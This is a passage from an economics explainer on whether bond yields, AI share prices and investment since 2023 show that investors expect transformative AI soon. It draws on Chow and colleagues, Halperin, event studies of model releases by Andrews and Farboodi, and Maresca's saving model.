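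The original post conceded that the trade fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before investors have time to react. Its authors replied that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason must believe both that AI will take over very suddenly and that the market is very inefficient. Another commenter thought that faster growth, along with dangers such as wars or terrorism using AI, would more likely come first. Traders could then see rates rise and take their profits. This seems to be the best answer to Graabak, though the profits may still be years away. This answer also implies that rates would start to rise only when investors expected the faster growth to begin soon.

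### Borrowing without waiting for the market

Chow and colleagues' other recommendation, to borrow now and spend the money, avoids the timing problem, but few people can borrow much this way. One commenter noted that nobody will lend a large unsecured sum for someone to spend or give away and mostly repay more than fifteen years later. Others replied that big institutions could do something similar by selling bonds they already own. But a hedge fund holds bonds because it expects their price to rise soon, and it gains nothing from spending its clients' money on itself. A pension fund does hold bonds to cover distant payments, but it could hardly justify to its members that it had stopped planning for 2045 because the world will probably have ended by then.

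A person with short timelines can benefit from borrowing at low rates, but rates are informative for forecasting only if such people borrow enough to push them up. A few thousand AI researchers with large mortgages won't have much effect on the market for US government debt. A speculator who is right can reinvest the winnings and place a bigger bet next time, but a borrower who spends the loan has no winnings to reinvest.

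### What one case does to the estimate

Much of the disagreement is about a single number, the chance that investors would have priced in short timelines if short timelines were correct. Call it d, and let p be the probability that someone gave to short timelines before looking at interest rates. As an illustration, suppose that real rates are always low when timelines are long. Low rates can then come about in two ways. Either timelines are long, which has probability 1 − p, or timelines are short and investors have missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd, so the probability of short timelines after seeing low rates is

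p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance that markets would have priced it (d) | Starting from p = 20% | Starting from p = 50% | Starting from p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 89% |

Someone who starts at 50% on short timelines and trusts the market should end up at 9%, while someone who thinks the market barely accounts for AI should hardly change their mind. The calculation assumes that rates would always be low if timelines were long, which slightly overstates the evidence because other things can raise rates too. If rates would be low in only 80% of such cases, the 9% becomes 11%.

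COVID-19 is a reason to lower d, but a single case can't lower it much unless d was a guess. Suppose someone's 90% estimate of d comes from ten earlier events, nine of which investors priced in time. Adding the pandemic as a failure lowers d to nine out of eleven, or 82%, and raises the probability of short timelines from 9% to 15%. This calculation assumes that the pandemic was a clear failure and is a fair comparison with AI, and people dispute both assumptions.

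The choice of case also matters, because people bring up COVID-19 as a case where investors looked slow, while Chow and colleagues chose examples where investors looked clever. Besides the lithium shares of 1954, they cite the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, after which investors seem to have worked out which company was responsible before any definitive information was public. In both examples, investors were reacting to something that had already happened. In early February 2020 they had to judge something that was still uncertain, which makes the pandemic the closer comparison with AI.

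This selection problem came up on the Future of Life Institute podcast, where the host said he knew people who had made fortunes from the pandemic, Nvidia and President Trump's tariffs. Halperin replied that nobody hears about the bets that fail. He said that as a teenager he had bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC before the 2008 financial crisis and sold them the week the market hit bottom. He also said that people who do the hard work of understanding AI should expect some reward for it. He did not discuss whether investors had been slow in 2020, and Chow's summary of replies does not mention COVID-19.

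Some cases are hard to classify. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when nuclear war seemed possible, yields on US government bonds apparently changed little after President Kennedy addressed the nation. The bonds were not inflation-linked, so their real rates are uncertain. The small change in yields could reflect a failure to price in a catastrophe or a correct judgment that there would be no war.

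The value of d also depends on the kind of AI. If growth picks up for several years before AI transforms the economy, investors will have the evidence and the time to profit from it, and d could be high. If an AI kills everyone with no warning, nobody will have made money by predicting it, and d could be close to zero.

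## What bond and stock prices since 2023 say about expected AI

If transformative AI is near and investors were just slow to notice, as the COVID-19 reply suggests, long-term real interest rates should have started to rise since January 2023 as investors caught on. They have risen by about one and a half percentage points. That is a big move for bonds, but AI is only one of several possible causes, and under the 2023 model, anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years should expect a much larger rise.

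### Real yields since 2022

The table gives yields on US inflation-linked bonds. All rows except the last are monthly averages from FRED, a public database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 10-year yields come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), and the 30-year yields come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The last row comes from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

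| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | −0.99% | −0.42% |
| December 2022 | 1.36% | 1.40% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| August 4, 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |

The US 30-year yield touched 3.03% on July 31. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, Reuters, 2026) reported that real yields in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. The 10-year real yield kept climbing and reached 2.92% on November 16, according to *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was similarly high in November 2008, during the financial crisis, when it averaged 2.89%.

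The timing of the rise in the 30-year yield doesn't fit investors steadily coming to expect more from AI. More than half of the rise since the end of 2021 came before Chow and colleagues published their post. The yield then rose about a percentage point by October 2023 and was slightly lower in October 2025, although AI improved enormously between those dates. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2025 that the rise up to then was probably due to central banks fighting inflation and not to AI. The yield started climbing again in 2026, and that rise is harder to explain.

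### Growth, borrowing and deficits

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary 10-year yields with inflation-linked ones and found that most of the increase between late February and late September was in real rates rather than in compensation for inflation.

A long-term yield consists of the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the bond, plus the term premium. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Lawler compared three models that make this split. All three attribute much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields to expected short-term rates, though they disagree about the term premium. This doesn't explain why investors expect higher short-term rates. They might expect the Federal Reserve to have to fight inflation, think the government is borrowing too much, or expect AI to make the economy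 grow faster.

The people Robertson interviewed mentioned nearly all of these causes, along with central banks' decision to stop buying bonds. They particularly emphasized borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double their total for all of 2025. The US government deficit was heading for $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP.

Borrowing on this scale can raise real rates even if nobody expects growth of 30%. Suppose many companies think a new data center will earn 8% a year. They will borrow at a real rate of 3%, and if savings are scarce, they will offer 4%. A household that had planned to spend $100,000 this year and $102,000 next year might then decide to spend $99,500 this year and about $102,500 next year. Its spending grows by 3% instead of 2%, as the Ramsey rule requires when σ is 1 and the rate rises by a point. The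 household has only postponed some spending. It doesn't expect to become extremely rich, and the companies' shareholders don't need to expect that either. Government deficits can raise real rates in the same way.

According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimated in October that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, with inflation and government deficits as the main factors. They attributed 70% of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and 25% to AI companies' debt. Expected productivity growth would then explain about 14% of the total rise. ING also pointed out that the 10-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, when in its view the case for faster productivity growth was arguably weaker.

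In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Brooks (2026) argued in August that the budget deficit was pushing up yields. He looked at which parts of the US economy save more than they invest and which borrow to cover the difference. In the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the country's entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, those companies were still net savers, and the government was absorbing their savings.

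This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies have used up the country's savings, at least up to March. Their bond sales grew very fast after that, but a full year of sales at the early 2026 pace would still be less than a fifth of the government deficit. Brooks's figures are much weaker evidence about expected growth, which accounts for most of the AI effect ING finds. If investors expect to be richer and demand a higher return before they will lend, the rate can rise before any company borrows more. A deficit that stays at 6% of GDP also explains a high rate better than it explains a sudden increase, unless lenders have grown more worried about the debt, as Brooks thinks they have. Still, ING and Brooks agree that deficits matter more than AI.

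If hopes for AI have been holding yields up, bad news about AI should lower them. On October 15 the ordinary 10-year yield dropped by 0.09 percentage points, to 5.10%, despite two high inflation reports that would normally have pushed it up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the drop to doubts about whether the AI investment boom could last. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar that week. If Yardeni is right, deficits can't be the only thing holding yields up. But investors who fear a bust also buy government bonds for safety, which lowers yields regardless of what raised them.

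The sell-off in AI shares on November 5 is also hard to interpret. The 7-year real yield fell from 2.51% to 2.46% that day, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 10-year real yield then rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.91% a week later. Such a quick rebound is some evidence against the view that AI is the main reason yields are high, but it is only one episode.

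### Set against the 2023 model

Suppose, for illustration, that AI caused the entire 1.56-point rise in the 30-year real yield between December 2022 and August 2026. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI within twenty years adds 1.1 points and a 45% chance adds about 3, so a 1.56-point rise would correspond to a chance of roughly 25%.

If AI caused only a fifth of the rise, or 0.3 points, the corresponding chance is about 6%. This figure is also illustrative, because ING's estimate covers the recent rise, not the whole rise since 2022, and part of the effect it attributes to AI comes from borrowing. Both calculations assume that investors gave transformative AI almost no chance at the end of 2022.

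Both figures are far below what short timelines imply. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, so something else would have to be holding that rate down by about five points.

An ordinary technology boom could easily account for the part of the rise that ING attributes to AI. Halperin told Fortune's Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly a point to real rates. In a survey he helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a point to GDP growth. By his rule, that would raise real rates by about half a point, or about a quarter of a point using the average estimate from his own paper. He forecast "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard" over the next five years,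 which would be remarkable but far short of 30% growth.

### What happens when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates is hard to explain because so many things affect it. Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of this problem by looking at how yields change around the release of major AI models. Other news arrives on those dates too, but its effects should mostly cancel out over many releases.

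Their 2025 study covered AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. According to MIT Sloan, the sample was 15 dates from five AI companies. Long-term bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. A July 2026 version extends the sample to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fall by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stay lower for about six weeks after a release. They start falling before the release, perhaps because outside testers often get early access.

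To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. If releases had no effect on yields, changes as extreme as those they found within 15 trading days of a release would occur about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Within 30 trading days, the figure is 13%. A different test, which shifts the yield data forward and backward in time, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is reasonably good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. The windows also overlap a lot, since 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025.

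Yields fell around the releases, although in the 2023 model they should rise when investors learn that transformative AI is closer. Halperin's explanation is that the new AI models disappointed investors. But Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and counted a release as good news about progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that date. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases, so investors would have to have been disappointed by the same models that impressed forecasters.

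Another possibility is that investors came to think an extreme outcome less likely. In a simple version of the standard theory, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited wealth by 0.098 points. Effects this large can't plausibly have accumulated from one release to the next. Thirty of them would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. Alternatively, investors would have had to start out believing that the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited wealth was nearly 3%, and real rates in 2022 were much too low for that. The effects may have faded after the six weeks, or the theory may be wrong.

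Andrews and Farboodi discuss other theories in which good news about AI lowers yields even if investors expect faster growth. AI might shift income toward wealthy people who save a large part of it, an explanation they take from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026). AI might also make the households that hold safe bonds poorer even as the economy grows. Or it might raise future tax revenue and so make US government debt safer.

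In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren confirmed that yields fall when a company releases a model and keeps its inner workings private. But yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The cumulative effect of both kinds of release is hard to distinguish from zero. So bond investors probably do react to AI news, but their reactions don't reveal how soon they expect transformative AI, or whether they expect it at all.

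### Other links between AI and interest rates

In the 2023 model, the prospect of AI raises rates because people see less reason to save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) derives even higher rates from a model in which people save as much as they can. Transformative AI takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labor is proportional to k^λ, where k is the household's capital relative to the average when AI arrives. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share and the model reduces to the 2023 one without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

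Households therefore race to accumulate capital. The race is futile, because they all save equally and nobody gets ahead, and the ordinary return on capital falls as more of it piles up. But bonds don't count toward a household's share of AI labor, so nobody will hold them unless they pay much more than capital does. Maresca calculates these starting rates:

| Timelines | How AI labor is shared | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
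|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to capital | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to capital | 16.34% | 12.47% |

If this model is right, real yields of around 3% are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Short-term rates also become informative, and in August 2026 the one-year US government yield was only about 4% before subtracting inflation. But the model also predicts that households would save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. And much depends on the assumption that holding bonds doesn't secure AI labor. If a dollar in government bonds secured as much AI labor as a dollar in capital, savers would want both, and bonds would no longer have to pay more.

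The argument about new goods supports the opposite conclusion. Halperin calls it one of the two or three best objections to his thesis and credits it to the economist Phil Trammell. A rich Mongol in the medieval Golden Horde could buy little with extra money except another horse. A rich person today can buy things no Mongol could have imagined, so an extra dollar is worth more than it would be if growth had only produced more horses. If AI leads to treatments that add decades to life, a dollar saved for that time might be worth more than a dollar spent now, even to someone who will be much richer. In the Ramsey rule, this amounts to a smaller σ.

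Halperin has two replies. The first is that past growth also brought new goods, and real rates were still higher when growth was higher. The second is that if incomes grow by 30% a year, people should be able to afford the new treatments without having saved for them. The second reply is persuasive if the treatments are cheap. If they are scarce and go to the highest bidder, whether a person gets one could depend on their savings, and then people have as much reason to save as in Maresca's race. The historical evidence is also inconclusive, because AI might produce a larger proportion of new goods than past growth did. Halperin knows of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new goods and how much from more of the existing ones.

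### AI shares and investment

AI shares have risen far more than interest rates. Halperin said in 2025 that Nvidia had gained about 1,000% since the original post, while the 30-year real rate had risen about one percentage point. Andrews and Farboodi wrote in The Japan Times that AI companies' valuations suggest investors expect enormous profits.

AI companies can make enormous profits without transforming the economy. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion by August 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, so sales it is already making account for much of its value. High share prices may also reflect workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Chen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, describes wondering whether AI would replace his job and realizing that technology shares could partly protect him, since they would probably gain if it did. People pay more for fire insurance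 than they expect to get back, and workers might likewise pay more for AI shares than the expected profits justify.

Share prices don't simply rise with signs of progress either. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new Astra model was AGI. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. An analyst told Roytburg that investors sell Nvidia to buy other AI shares. Investors were apparently judging which companies would win, so the price changes are weak evidence of how much AI would change the world.

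Investment is better evidence in one respect, because companies lose money if they build data centers that nobody needs. The largest technology companies' investment spending was running at around 2% of US GDP a year in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, combine data on such spending with industry forecasts and infer that companies expect high GDP growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. But a company might invest mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival.

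The spending could pay off without AI raising economic growth to anywhere near 30%. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center operators need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. Even the higher figure is only about $2 trillion a year, or around 2% of world output.

Shares moved before rates, the order Shulman predicted. Most of Nvidia's gain up to 2025 came while the 30-year real yield was roughly flat, and the yield began to climb again only in 2026, as AI companies doubled their borrowing. This pattern could mean that investors are gradually coming to expect transformative AI, but it could also come from an ordinary investment boom, in which shareholders bid up the companies they expect to profit and the companies then borrow to build.
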